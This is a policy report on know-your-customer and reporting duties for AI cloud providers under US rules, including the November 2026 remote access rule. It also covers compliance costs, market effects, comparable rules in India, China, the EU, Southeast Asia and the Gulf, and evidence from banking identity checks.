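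It is easier to keep a customer's trade secrets from the public than from a cloud provider that competes with the customer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the government to keep AI reports confidential and exempt them from Freedom of Information Act requests, and that law already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. But confidentiality doesn't help the customer if the competing provider prepares the report. Voci would have the provider report only the amount of computing and the type of infrastructure, which it can mostly work out without questioning the customer.

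### European data protection

Disputes about American access to data in Europe are older than the proposal. *Access to Data Across Borders* (Daskal, 2017) recounts how Microsoft refused in 2013 to comply with a US warrant for emails stored in Dublin. The CLOUD Act, which European officials often criticise, has since given US authorities a legal process for obtaining data that American providers hold abroad. Voci also cites the *Schrems II* case, in which the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The EU approved a replacement in July 2023. Voci feared that anything resembling new American surveillance could provoke another European response.

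CDT considers the two-year retention period inconsistent with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which often requires companies to delete personal data that they aren't using. Because the regulation protects people rather than companies, it would protect the home addresses of a Kenyan start-up's founders but wouldn't prevent a Frankfurt reseller from disclosing how many chips the start-up had rented.

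The reseller couldn't justify collecting those addresses by citing an American rule alone, because the regulation's "legal obligation" ground covers only duties under EU or member-state law. It would need another ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the founders' privacy, which is easier to show for a 5,000-chip contract than for one cheap server. The American rule and the EU regulation do conflict, but that doesn't make every identity check in Europe unlawful.

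Sending the data to Washington is harder to justify than collecting it. BSA suggested that developers report to their own governments, which would then share the information. Voci wanted to limit reports to customers from countries of concern, which would reduce friction with European customers. Even with that limit, a German data-center operator would have to consider European law before giving BIS personal details of a Chinese customer's shareholders. The same problem could already arise when an operator applies for a licence under the remote access rule of November 2026.

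CCIA also mentioned conflicts with privacy laws in sixteen US states. These matter less, because a valid federal rule overrides conflicting state laws.

### What the proposed remedies would fix

| Remedy | What it helps with | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| High computing threshold | Spares ordinary users, journalists and dissidents | Large developers' trade secrets; the Stored Communications Act |
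| Less data in each report | Trade secrets; some European concerns | The Stored Communications Act, if the report identifies the customer |
| Early deletion | Theft | Investigations that start late |
| Legal process before disclosure | The Stored Communications Act; the provider's right to object | The government must know whom to ask about |
| Customers file their own reports | The Stored Communications Act; providers that compete with their customers | Dishonest customers |
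| Confidential filings | Publication of trade secrets | Theft from the government; providers that compete with their customers |

Voci's threshold is 10²⁶ operations on advanced chips within a limited period, such as three months. At 40 percent utilisation, reaching it in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s. Renting them would cost around $140 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. The rule would not affect a dissident's website. The time limit exempts customers who reach the total slowly through other work, but it creates a loophole. A developer using 30,000 H100s for 100 days would perform just over 10²⁶ operations without reaching that number in any 90-day period.

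Under BSA's plan for customers to file their own reports, the provider would only check that the customer had notified the government. If the customer hadn't, the Stored Communications Act would probably prevent the provider from telling Commerce. The provider could still withhold the chips until it saw proof of filing. If Commerce later doubted the customer's figures, it could subpoena the provider's records.

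Requiring legal process for every disclosure would protect customers better, but it would remove much of the early warning the training report was meant to provide. As a compromise, providers could report anonymous totals, such as the number of foreign customers with more than 30,000 chips, and Commerce could subpoena the names if it had a reason. The Act might not allow even this, particularly if a provider had only one such customer and its identity was widely known.

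No threshold works for the cheap servers that hackers rent, because one high enough to exempt ordinary users would also exempt the hackers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) saw more potential in exempting providers that run programmes to detect abuse, with due process before Commerce revokes an exemption. That could reduce the identity data that providers hold, but it would also mean closer monitoring.

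## What do these duties cost, and who gains or loses in the market?

A provider spends some staff time checking a customer and can lose the whole contract if it turns the customer away. The 2024 proposal on cloud customers would mostly have imposed the costs of checking. The remote access rule of November 2026 imposes both costs, and it makes some companies wait for a licence before they can receive any chips.

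### The official estimate for identity checks

The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that its proposal would cost American providers between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the number of resellers is uncertain. For the low figure, Commerce assumed that 20 of 25 providers would need a new identification program. For the high figure, it assumed that all 1,837 would.

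| Task for one provider | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rule | $1,806, once | $1,806, once |
| Write the identification program | $9,440, once | $9,440, once |
| Identify new customers | $3,894 a year (100 accounts) | $38,940 a year (1,000 accounts) |
| Update the program | $4,872 a year | $39,624 a year |
| File the annual certificate | $1,729 a year | $3,617 a year |
| Help foreign resellers comply | $15,730, once | $15,730, once |
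| Handle reports on resellers and AI training | $4,084 a year | $11,000 a year |

The last two rows apply only to some providers, as Commerce thought that roughly half had a foreign reseller.

These figures cover only the working time of managers and lawyers. Commerce assumed that identifying a customer, verifying the details and recording the result would take 20 minutes, and it included no costs for software or secure storage. It also assumed that a report on a large AI training run would take an average of 20 minutes. That seems far too little, since the provider would have to get many of the details from the customer.

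The high estimate probably includes too many providers and too few customers. It counts every telecommunications reseller, and it assumes that no provider would open more than 1,000 relevant accounts a year, which is very low for a hyperscaler. At Commerce's rate, a company that signed up a million foreign customers a year would spend $39 million, though it would presumably automate the checks and spend less. That $39 million is nearly a quarter of the high estimate for the whole industry.

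Commerce's estimate of the government's own costs also has an arithmetic problem. Commerce expected two officials to spend ten hours each on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour, and gave the total as $409,200, but those numbers multiply to $1,023,000.

Commerce lacked the data to put a dollar value on the cyberattacks the rule might prevent, so its analysis can't show whether the checks would be worth their cost.

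Industry groups mostly objected to costs that Commerce's estimate leaves out, such as the business that providers and resellers might lose over confidential information. The estimate does not include any lost sales. Commerce acknowledged that foreign resellers would have their own compliance costs but did not estimate them.

### Why small providers pay more per customer

Some of these costs are the same however many customers a provider has. The cost of each new customer is therefore:

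cost per customer = yearly fixed cost ÷ new customers + $39

A small provider with 100 new foreign customers a year and no foreign resellers would have a fixed cost of about $8,100 a year, based on Commerce's low figures and its method of spreading one-time costs over ten years. That is $81 per customer, or $120 with the $39 check on each customer.

A large provider might have 100,000 new foreign customers and several foreign resellers. By Commerce's high estimates, its fixed cost is about $57,800, seven times as much, but this adds only 58 cents per customer. Its total cost is just under $40 per customer.

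If the customer rents a server for $20 a month, the small provider spends half of the first year's revenue from that customer on compliance, and the large one spends a sixth. Commerce considered exempting small providers but decided against it because attackers would use them. Its proposal would let an American reseller adopt its supplier's identification program. The reseller would have less to draft but would still have to do all the work of checking customers.

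For AI clusters, identifying the customer costs little compared with the value of the contract. In the earlier example, 1,000 H100s for six months cost about $8.8 million. If a lawyer spent 100 hours tracing the customer's owners, at the $157 an hour that Commerce assumes, the work would cost $15,700, or less than 0.2 percent of the contract.

A small neocloud could still be at a disadvantage if it needed a full-time specialist. At the same rate, one lawyer working 2,000 hours a year costs $314,000, about 3 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million a year. A company that takes in $10 billion could hire ten such lawyers for about 0.03 percent of its revenue.

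### Would customers go elsewhere?

Opponents of these duties often warn that customers will move to foreign clouds or Chinese chips. The warning about foreign clouds applies mainly to the 2024 proposal, which covers American companies and servers in the United States. A customer in Brazil who didn't want to show a passport could rent from a European company's data center in Europe.

Switching to a foreign cloud does much less to avoid the remote access rule, because the rule depends on which chips are used. A Chinese developer that leaves an American provider in Osaka for a Japanese one will face the same restriction if both use Nvidia chips. Its alternatives are Chinese chips, smuggled chips, rentals below the threshold, or a data center in the United States.

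The 2024 proposal never took effect, so there is no direct evidence on how many customers identity checks would drive away. Chinese companies were already renting from non-American providers before the November rule. Introl, a data center services company, values Tencent's contracts with Datasection in Japan at $1.2 billion. But Tencent could generally have rented from an American cloud company too, so the contracts don't show that American rules pushed it away.

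The move to Chinese chips is also still a forecast. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues, Chinese developers may now train their models in China and run them overseas. That would give Chinese chipmakers more of the training business. Foreign data centers could keep some of the work of answering user requests.

Supporters argue that restricting Chinese customers protects American developers. It could do so by slowing their Chinese competitors or by freeing chips for American companies to rent. The second effect is probably small. If Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s abroad, that was about 3 percent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

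Rental prices had been rising before the rule. *Neoclouds*, by measuredai, cites an index from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put an H100 on a one-year contract at about $1.95 an hour in May 2025 and $2.65 a year later. An operator that loses a Chinese tenant in such a market has a fair chance of finding another. There is no good evidence yet of the rule's own effect on prices, which could go either way because the rule removes some demand but also delays new supply.

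### The first weeks of the remote access rule

Within a week of the rule taking effect, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that their orders would not ship, according to *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report based on three unnamed sources. Nvidia declined to comment, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The reported halt did not include Brazil, the fifth country for which the rule requires a licence.

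The amount of trade at stake is hard to judge. Nvidia recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026). But a company can book a sale in Singapore and deliver the servers elsewhere, so this figure is a poor guide to how many were going to the four countries. A temporary exception allows some servers already in transit on 19 November to arrive by 21 December.

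Banks also reacted quickly, suspending $500 million in credit for a project linked to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). A bank normally expects the tenant's rent to repay such a loan, and now the operator might get neither the servers nor permission to serve the tenant. ByteDance is an obvious candidate for the rule's exemption for recommender systems, so if the project was meant for recommending videos, the banks may have stopped lending for a use that needs no remote access licence.

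Nanos and colleagues add that operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. They may find few local buyers. Morrison Foerster explain that the five-country licence requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian operator would generally need a licence to sell its chips to another Malaysian company, but could sell to an American company in Malaysia without one if the required reports were filed.

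#### The $12.58 billion estimate

AIAIAI.FYI reports that, as of 4 December, SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. This is the largest published figure for the rule's commercial effect. AIAIAI.FYI's summary doesn't explain how SemiAnalysis found or valued the deals, and the site labels the story as reported but not independently confirmed.

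The $12.58 billion figure is plausible in size, as it equals about ten contracts like Tencent's. The number of chips it would cover depends on how long the contracts were. At $2.65 an hour, it would pay for about 540,000 H100s for one year, which is most of the estimated 670,000 that Chinese companies were renting, or 180,000 for three years, which is about a quarter.

The whole amount shouldn't be counted as a loss, because a delayed contract may go ahead once BIS grants a licence, and an operator may rent the same chips to someone else. Nanos and colleagues also cite a figure of at least $11 billion for 2026, from public trade statistics. That figure appears to measure the value of chip shipments, not cloud contracts, so the two amounts shouldn't be added together.

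#### Three causes of lost business

Very little of this disruption comes from the cost of identifying customers. The rule can hold up business in three ways, and a company may face more than one of them:

- **Refusing restricted companies.** A Japanese operator that can't get a licence for a large Chinese tenant loses that tenant's rent. This is the loss the rule intends.
- **Waiting for a shipping licence.** A Malaysian operator with only Malaysian customers loses revenue while its servers sit in a warehouse. For 1,000 H100s, a 90-day delay costs about $5.7 million at $2.65 an hour.
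- **Proving who the customers are.** An operator with no restricted customers may still have to satisfy its suppliers and bank of that. One executive complained that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

The halt in server shipments is mostly the second kind of cost, and the suspended loan is probably the first. SemiAnalysis's total may well include both. The distinction matters because BIS could reduce the second and third kinds by processing licences quickly and publishing clear instructions, without letting restricted companies rent any more chips.

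Refusal also affects small providers differently than compliance costs do. The rule lets an operator rent up to 758 H100s to restricted companies without a remote access licence, which would bring in about $17.6 million a year at $2.65 per GPU-hour, so a small operator with a few small Chinese customers might lose nothing. But neoclouds often build a whole site for one customer on a multi-year contract. If that customer is Chinese, the operator could lose nearly all of the site's revenue, whereas a hyperscaler would have many other customers.

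### American companies in the five countries

The shipping licence gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian neocloud each want 1,000 H100s for neighbouring buildings in Johor. Microsoft can receive them without the licence if the exporter files reports. The Malaysian company has to wait for BIS to decide, so it can't promise its customers or bank a delivery date. A Malaysian hospital that needs computing soon has a good reason to choose Microsoft.

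Smaller American neoclouds also benefit from the exemption, but Amsterdam-based Nebius apparently would not. Local companies could recover some business by renting buildings and power to American cloud companies, since a shipment appears to be exempt if the American tenant is its final recipient. They would earn steady rent but give up the more valuable business of selling computing.

SemiAnalysis made a similar complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, arguing that it was designed to favour Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign providers and that it endangered colocation companies' plans in the middle tier of countries. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, so nobody could measure the effect. The November rule is narrower, but it creates much the same advantage in these five countries.

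American companies may not be benefiting yet. The reports about Dell and Supermicro don't specify whether the halt includes American buyers in the four countries. If the halt does include them, the exemption will help them little until shipments resume.

BIS has a security reason for the exemption, because it can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. But where a company is headquartered is a poor measure of how well it checks its customers. An American neocloud with careless checks gets its chips without this licence, while a Singapore company with excellent checks has to apply for one. If the aim is to steer business to trustworthy providers, BIS could vet individual operators and exempt those that pass, as it set out to do for foreign data centers in 2024. Foreign companies would then have a commercial reason to spend money on better checks.

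## What do other countries require of their providers?

A provider outside the United States may have to satisfy its own government as well as BIS. India and China require cloud companies to identify their customers. Most other governments active in this field regulate the data-center building, the AI model or the movement of chips, and so learn little about who rents computing power.

### India

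India's cyber-incident agency, CERT-In, complained that companies often couldn't supply the information it needed to investigate attacks. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) therefore require data centers, cloud companies, virtual-server companies and virtual private network (VPN) services to record:

- the customer's validated name;
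- a validated address and contact numbers;
- the dates of hire;
- the IP addresses that the customer receives or uses;
- the email address, IP address and time of sign-up;
- the purpose of hiring the service;
- the customer's "ownership pattern".

India requires providers to keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The US proposed a rule in 2024 for similar reasons, but it would require only two years of retention and wouldn't make providers record the customer's purpose. India's rule covers both Indian and foreign customers, so providers don't have to work out who is foreign.

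The directions set no computing threshold. They name data centers as well as cloud companies, so each company in a chain of providers should have a file on its own customer. If a cloud company rents space in a Mumbai data center and sells capacity to a start-up, the data center has to record the cloud company, which in turn has to record the start-up.

The directions don't define "ownership pattern", so one provider might trace a customer's owners up to the ultimate parent, while another might list only the direct shareholders. The directions are also vague about validation. An annex lists acceptable identity documents, such as passports and driving licences, but only the paragraph on cryptocurrency companies refers to it.

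The provider keeps the file until CERT-In asks for it in order to deal with or prevent a cyber incident. A customer might well give "AI training" as its purpose, but the provider wouldn't have to report it. The directions require companies to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours, but an ordinary training run isn't an incident.

#### Providers' reactions and enforcement

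VPN companies objected most strongly, since many of them promise not to keep records of what their users do. SFLC.in's *Comments on New CERT-In Direction* points out that these companies didn't ask for the required details at the time. ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from India in 2022 because of the rule, but they could still offer customers Indian IP addresses from machines in other countries. A company that rents out thousands of AI chips can't move as easily.

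EFF, an American digital-rights group, called the rule an indiscriminate retention mandate that infringes on privacy and the presumption of innocence. The government made no exception for small customers, but CERT-In (2022) postponed providers' duty to validate names, addresses and contact numbers, ultimately to 25 September 2022. The requirements for the other fields applied from late June.

When the directions came out, The Quint reported a maximum penalty of a year in prison, a fine of 100,000 rupees (about $1,300), or both. Parliament raised the maximum fine to 10 million rupees in 2023. There is little public evidence that India has punished a cloud company for missing or false customer records. Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores in early 2025 after the government intervened, but that is weak evidence of how it treats cloud companies. It is therefore hard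 to know how accurate India's four years of customer records are.

### China

China's law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, expressly covers cloud services and server hosting. A provider must obtain the customer's real identity when it signs the contract and refuse customers who won't give it. In serious cases the authorities can fine the provider up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and revoke its licence.

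Similar rules apply to some AI services. Companies that offer tools for generating text, images, audio or video must verify users' identities, for instance through a phone number, national identity number or business registration number. If a public AI service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the government. These requirements don't depend on how much computing power it took to train the model.

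These rules affect how much BIS gains from the KYC condition in its January 2026 policy on chips for China. Chinese law already requires Chinese cloud companies to know their customers' names. The American condition adds a duty to check those customers against the parties that US rules bar, which a Chinese company may be reluctant to do.

India and China both had identification rules before the Commerce Department published its 2024 proposal. This weakens CCIA's warning that other governments could copy an American rule, although such a rule might make India's and China's easier to defend.

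### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places the reporting duty on developers. A developer that breaks the rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

European energy law requires owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year on the site, including its location, capacity, energy use and water use. The reports don't name the tenants. Five hundred kilowatts is enough for about 400 H100s, so the threshold is far below that of any American proposal for a register, except perhaps the one in the draft superintelligence treaty.

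The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud and data center companies to give national authorities their names, addresses, contact details and IP address ranges for a register, and to send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. It also requires companies that register domain names to collect and verify the registrant's details, but a company that rents out 5,000 AI chips has no such duty. The 2024 US proposal would require identity checks for servers but not for domain name registration.

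The Commission has also been preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act. In its 2025 public consultation, it presented the law mainly as a way to build more data centers and depend less on foreign clouds. Customer identification was not an announced aim, and as of December 2026 the law imposes no such duty.

### The United Kingdom and South Korea

Britain classified data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would regulate data centers with at least 1 megawatt of IT capacity, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to manage security risks, report serious incidents within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. They would also have to notify customers likely to be affected by an incident. An operator needs a contact list for that, but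 it doesn't need to know who owns those customers or what they are computing. The data center duties depend on further regulations, so operators probably don't have to comply yet.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, companies responsible for AI systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet other criteria must assess and reduce the risks and submit the results to the science ministry. The duty applies to companies that develop AI or offer AI products and services, and renting out chips alone doesn't appear to trigger it. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

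### Malaysia

In July 2025 Malaysia began regulating the movement of American AI chips out of the country. The trade ministry, MITI, announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that all such shipments would need a permit. It relied on a "catch-all" power in the Strategic Trade Act, which requires a company to give 30 days' notice if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse an item or use it for a restricted activity.

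The announced permit requirement is therefore broader than the legal power behind it. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* describes the catch-all as a control on goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A trader sending H100s to an ordinary Chinese internet company might argue that it had no reason to suspect any such use. MITI called the permit a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to its regular control list. Listing them would remove much of the doubt about whether such sales need a permit.

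The directive covers complete computers as well as separate chips, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, so a smuggler can't avoid it by shipping servers. But it doesn't apply to bringing chips into Malaysia for use there, or to renting them out. If a Malaysian data center rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, it doesn't need a permit because the chips stay in the data center.

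### Singapore

Singapore relies on advice and its criminal law. Singapore Customs' *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (April 2025) "encouraged" businesses to adopt KYC practices and screen end users, but doesn't require them to. Singapore doesn't generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

Singapore prosecutes people who lie to get around other countries' export controls. In a fraud case that began in early 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, and the server sales involved were worth about $390 million, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore targets businesses and individuals violating or circumventing other countries' export controls*. Prosecutors charged another person in April 2026 (Yong, 2026, *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*), alleging that she conspired to mislead Dell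 about which company would use its servers.

Fraud law applies even without an export rule, because the offence is the false statement to the supplier. It therefore can't stop a rental that the buyer discloses. For example, a Singapore company that told Dell it planned to rent servers to a Chinese developer would not have deceived Dell.

Singapore will soon license its larger providers. Parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, as Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*. Data centers of 3 megawatts or more will need a licence that mainly covers energy efficiency, and those of 10 megawatts or more will also need one for security and resilience. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers are large enough to need both. The regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10 percent of its Singapore turnover.

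Cloud companies need the security licence if they earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* explains that this threshold is meant to capture companies whose failure would seriously affect the country. The threshold is much less suited to finding risky customers. A neocloud that rented space in someone else's building and served only foreign AI developers would fall below it, however many chips it had, because it would have no revenue from Singapore users.

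The announced duties cover security, disaster recovery and incident reporting. The government is still writing the detailed rules, and it could later use a licence as a basis for customer checks if Parliament's wording allows it.

### Responses to the November 2026 rule

Malaysia first told companies to comply with the US AI chip rules. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that the government would inform all 117 approved data center projects once Washington had communicated the requirements, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He wanted clarification about licences and about services to third parties. Goh's *US AI chip blacklist* (2026) reports that a few days later Malaysia urged operators to cut ties with seven companies that the United States had just added to its Entity List.

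Malaysia had a commercial reason to cooperate. Even before BIS published the rule, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned data centers had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

But the government soon found that it lacked the records to help. On 1 December, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia's permit rule covers chips leaving the country, so it doesn't produce a list of importers. Johari had said in November that he had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data center tenants.

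The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept that American companies could export the chips they make there only to the United States. But it would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Both statements are about manufacturing, so they leave open whether Malaysia would help enforce an American decision about who may rent chips in a Malaysian data center.

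The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that by 6 December Anwar had told two ministers to assess the restrictions' effect on Malaysian companies and was hoping for a common position among Southeast Asian countries.

Singapore was more guarded. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said it would work to preserve "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its chip investigations despite repeated requests for information.

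#### Gulf assurances

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia negotiated access to American chips before the November rule. In May 2025 the Emirates promised to align their national security rules more closely with American ones and to protect US technology from diversion. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

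These assurances can be stricter than a general law because the United States can withhold the next shipment. But they bind only particular companies, and their detailed terms aren't public. Outsiders can't tell how much G42 or Humain must report about individual customers, or whether a smaller Gulf provider has to do anything similar.

### How far could the rules recognise one another?

| Country | Who must act | What they identify or report | Threshold | Sanction |
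|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Data centers; cloud, virtual-server and VPN companies | Customer's identity, ownership and purpose | None | Up to a year in prison, a fine of 10 million rupees, or both |
| China | Cloud and hosting companies; some AI services | Customer's real identity | None | For cloud companies, up to 5 million yuan and loss of licence |
| EU, AI Act | AI developers | The model | 10²⁵ training operations | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
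| EU, energy law | Data center owners and operators | The site and its energy use | 500 kilowatts | Set by each member state |
| United Kingdom (bill) | Data center operators | Cyber incidents | 1 megawatt; 10 for in-house sites | Up to £17 million or 4% of turnover |
| South Korea | AI companies | Risk assessment and safety measures | 10²⁶ training operations, plus other criteria | Up to 30 million won for ignoring an order |
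| Malaysia | Anyone moving US AI chips out of or through the country | Planned shipment | Knowledge or suspicion of restricted use | Legal action under the Strategic Trade Act |
| Singapore | Large data centers and cloud companies | Security incidents and outages | 10 megawatts, or S$100 million in local revenue | Up to S$1 million or 10% of local turnover |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | G42 and Humain | Reports to the United States; details not public | Set by the US authorisation | Loss of access to chips |

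The developers' reports would be the easiest to combine. The EU and South Korea both count the total operations used in training, so a company could use one calculation for both. South Korea's threshold is higher, so any model above it is also above the EU's. The two governments would still want different documents about the model's safety.

Customer files could be shared as evidence, but a government couldn't simply accept another country's approval of a customer. Suppose the Indian subsidiary of a Shenzhen company rents 1,000 H100s in Mumbai. The Indian provider meets the requirements of Indian law by recording the subsidiary's name, address, ownership and purpose. If the provider traced the ownership all the way up, the same file would also show that an American licence is needed. India's check can therefore save work on the American one, but American law would still require a licence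 after the provider had met India's requirements.

Registers of data-center buildings would help less. A cluster of 759 H100s, just over the remote access rule's threshold, needs about 0.95 megawatts. If it were alone on its site, its operator would have to report under EU energy law, but the report wouldn't reveal a Chinese tenant. The site would fall slightly below the British threshold and well below both of Singapore's.

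The most useful first step is probably for governments to exchange the records they already have. BIS will now receive licence applications and regular reports that cover many of the chips entering Malaysia, which is roughly the list Johari asked for. Such filings are generally confidential under American law, but the Commerce Department can release them when that is in the national interest. Malaysia could also act without American help by requiring importers of advanced chips to register with its trade ministry.

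## How well do identity checks work, judging by banking and by computing so far?

American banks have had to verify customers' identities under federal law since 2003, so banking offers two decades of evidence, though people disagree about what it shows. Egan and Heim modelled their 2023 proposal for computing on these checks. There is much less evidence from computing, and most of it comes from cases that journalists or investigators uncovered.

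### How the checks work in American banking

Suppose a small furniture importer opens an account at a US bank. The bank has four duties:

1. **Identify the customer.** It collects the company's name, address and tax number, and verifies them with documents or a database.
2. **Find the owners.** It identifies everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company, and one person who controls it. Banks have had to do this since 2018.
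3. **Monitor the account.** Software compares payments with what the bank expects from such a business. If the importer starts receiving cash from dozens of unrelated people, the software raises an alert and an analyst investigates.
4. **Report suspicions.** If the analyst finds no innocent explanation and the payments come to at least $5,000, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. It normally has 30 days to do so and must not tell the customer.

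Banks also report cash transactions above $10,000, even if nothing about them looks suspicious. A bank doesn't need proof of a crime to file a suspicious activity report, and it doesn't have to close the account after filing one. The report goes into a database that investigators can search.

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

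### What banks' reports achieve

The government and the banks cite very different figures for how useful these reports are. Several of these figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at six federal law enforcement agencies who used banks' reports, 2015–2018 (GAO) | About 72% | How often a report made a difference |
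| Criminal tax and financial cases recommended for prosecution in which the main suspect appeared in a report, 2022–2024 (Internal Revenue Service) | About 87% | Whether the report started or helped the case |
| Suspicious activity reports that led investigators to contact the bank, 2017 (Bank Policy Institute, an industry group) | Median of 4% | Reports that investigators used without contacting the bank |
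| Cash reports that investigators opened (GAO) | About 5% | Reports that may help a later case |
| Criminal proceeds confiscated in the EU, 2010–2014 (Europol) | 1.1% | Crimes that the checks deterred |

These figures are compatible because an investigator who already has a suspect can often find that person in the database, even though nobody ever opens most of the reports in it. Banks' reports are therefore fairly useful in investigations already under way, but there is much less evidence that they prevent crime.

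Compliance is expensive, but estimates of the total are rough. In a GAO study of eleven banks, costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. These costs were about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at the three largest. A survey for LexisNexis, which sells compliance products, put the total for the United States and Canada at $61 billion a year.

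The researcher Ronald Pol concluded in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy deprives criminals of less than 0.1 percent of their money, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover. The comparison is useful but probably understates what the policy achieves. Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, and a launderer who has to pay for front companies and false invoices is worse off even if the police never seize anything.

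Better evidence on the identification step comes from an experiment that Findley, Nielson and Sharman described in their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*. Posing as consultants, they wrote to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries and asked to set up a company whose owner would stay confidential. Among the firms that replied, 48 percent didn't ask for proper identification and 22 percent didn't ask for any. Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. Many countries have tightened their rules since, but the experiment suggests that a country's laws alone don't show how well its firms check identity.

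Large, heavily regulated companies can also neglect their duties for years. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to prosecutors, it had left 92 percent of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years, and three money-laundering networks had moved over $670 million through its accounts.

### Too many reports and too few customers

Banks can face large fines for failing to report a launderer but usually face no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, so they have an incentive to report anything doubtful. The economist Előd Takáts described the result as "crying wolf," where fines that are too high lead banks to file so many reports that investigators can't tell which ones matter.

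In 2017, 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, according to the Bank Policy Institute. If investigators contacted the banks about 4 percent of those reports, that was roughly 25,600 reports, or one for every 625 alerts. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators tried to reduce the excess by telling banks that they needn't write a justification each time they decided not to file.

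Fixed thresholds make the problem worse over time. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from the early 1970s. GAO calculated that if it had risen with inflation, it would have been about $73,000 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer cash reports. A computing threshold can also become outdated, and much faster, as chips get cheaper.

Banks can also avoid risk by dropping customers. In a GAO survey of banks near the Mexican border, about 80 percent of the banks had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk. Money-transfer companies and charities working abroad have also had accounts closed. A bank may earn a few hundred dollars a year from such an account, too little to pay for many hours of investigation.

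#### The ownership register

A company can lie to its bank about who owns it, so the bank needs a record to check the answer against. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to create one by requiring most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to file and expected filing to cost them nearly $23 billion in the first year.

In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company created in the United States from reporting its owners to the federal government. The duty now covers only foreign companies that register to do business there, and they don't have to name American owners. Banks must still ask corporate customers about their owners, but they have no complete federal register against which to check domestic companies' answers.

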